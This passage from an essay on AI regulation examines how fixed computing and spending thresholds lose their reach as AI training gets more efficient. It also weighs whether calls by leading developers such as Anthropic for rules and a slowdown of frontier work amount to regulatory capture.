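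There may also be less time than the plan assumes. Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that AI will transform society within about ten years. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks extremely capable AI is likely if current trends last only another year or two. Anthropic had spent years supporting measures that kept options open, but by June 2026 Amodei judged that "these are not enough".

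### How a clear rule goes out of date

The clearest example of Winter and Bullock's worry about poor rules is the choice of a trigger, the test that determines which developers a law covers. Computing and spending triggers are both clear in advance. A computing trigger is based on the number of operations used to train a model, as in California's threshold of 10^26. A spending trigger is based on the company's budget, as the FRONTIER Act would use for its heavier duties.

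The number of operations used to train a model is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. By this formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would have to learn from about 520 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. That is many times more text than developers normally use, so the law will almost never apply to a model of this size.

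Such a model can still be capable. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which is exactly this size, achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Better selection of training data was the main reason. These benchmarks cover only some of a model's abilities, however, and a small model may be much weaker at the dangerous tasks that worry lawmakers.

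A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. A year later it would be below both. The law would still be clear, but it would no longer cover a model that lawmakers once considered dangerous enough to regulate.

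A spending trigger can become outdated even faster because computing also gets cheaper. If the price of each operation also fell by 30% a year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $54 million in two years. Prices for using AI are already falling faster than those of any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Training costs may not fall as quickly, but some of the same improvements lower them too.

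Fixed thresholds can also cover too many developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A threshold that covers three companies today may cover thirty in a few years, including some far behind the frontier that pose little new risk.

A spending trigger applies to the whole company, so a developer cannot avoid it by making each model slightly smaller. It works best if the danger comes mainly from the richest laboratories. A computing trigger suits a law about particular models better, but it does not count the extra computing that a finished model may use to reason through a difficult question.

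Winter and Bullock would let officials update definitions more quickly than a legislature can. That keeps the rule relevant, but developers then have to guess where the next threshold will be. A fixed schedule of reviews, with a year's notice before any change, would reduce the guesswork. Regulators would still want to update the threshold as the technology changes, while a developer planning three years ahead would want it to stay the same.

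### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

Some critics suspect that leading developers ask for clear rules because smaller companies could not afford to follow them. Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. A $5 million audit would use up a tenth of the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales. Anthropic would take in $5 million in less than an hour at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

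Anthropic's position makes it reasonable to suspect that its call for a slowdown is self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow down. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that an earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after Anthropic reportedly filed papers for its share sale. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics accuse the company of regulatory capture.

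Two facts do not fit the accusation well. The heaviest duties in the main American laws and bills apply only to developers with very large revenues or budgets, so a small start-up would not have to pay for the audit in the example, though a medium-sized developer that has just crossed a threshold has more reason to complain. Anthropic also gave up six weeks of training time without any promise that its rivals would do the same.

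A company that wanted only clear and convenient rules would ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits, and it would probably oppose some of Amodei's proposals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants courts to hold AI companies responsible for harm caused by carelessness, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

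More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). They work for competitors, so they cannot all have been trying to protect the same company's lead. They could still share an interest in keeping newcomers out, and many probably own shares in their employers.

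Whether a proposal is sincere or selfish is a poor guide to whether it will crush small competitors or make the public safer. Anthropic's conflict of interest is clearest over China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills intended to restrain Chinese AI development. Amodei defends export controls as a way to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it would gain from tighter controls even if his argument is correct.
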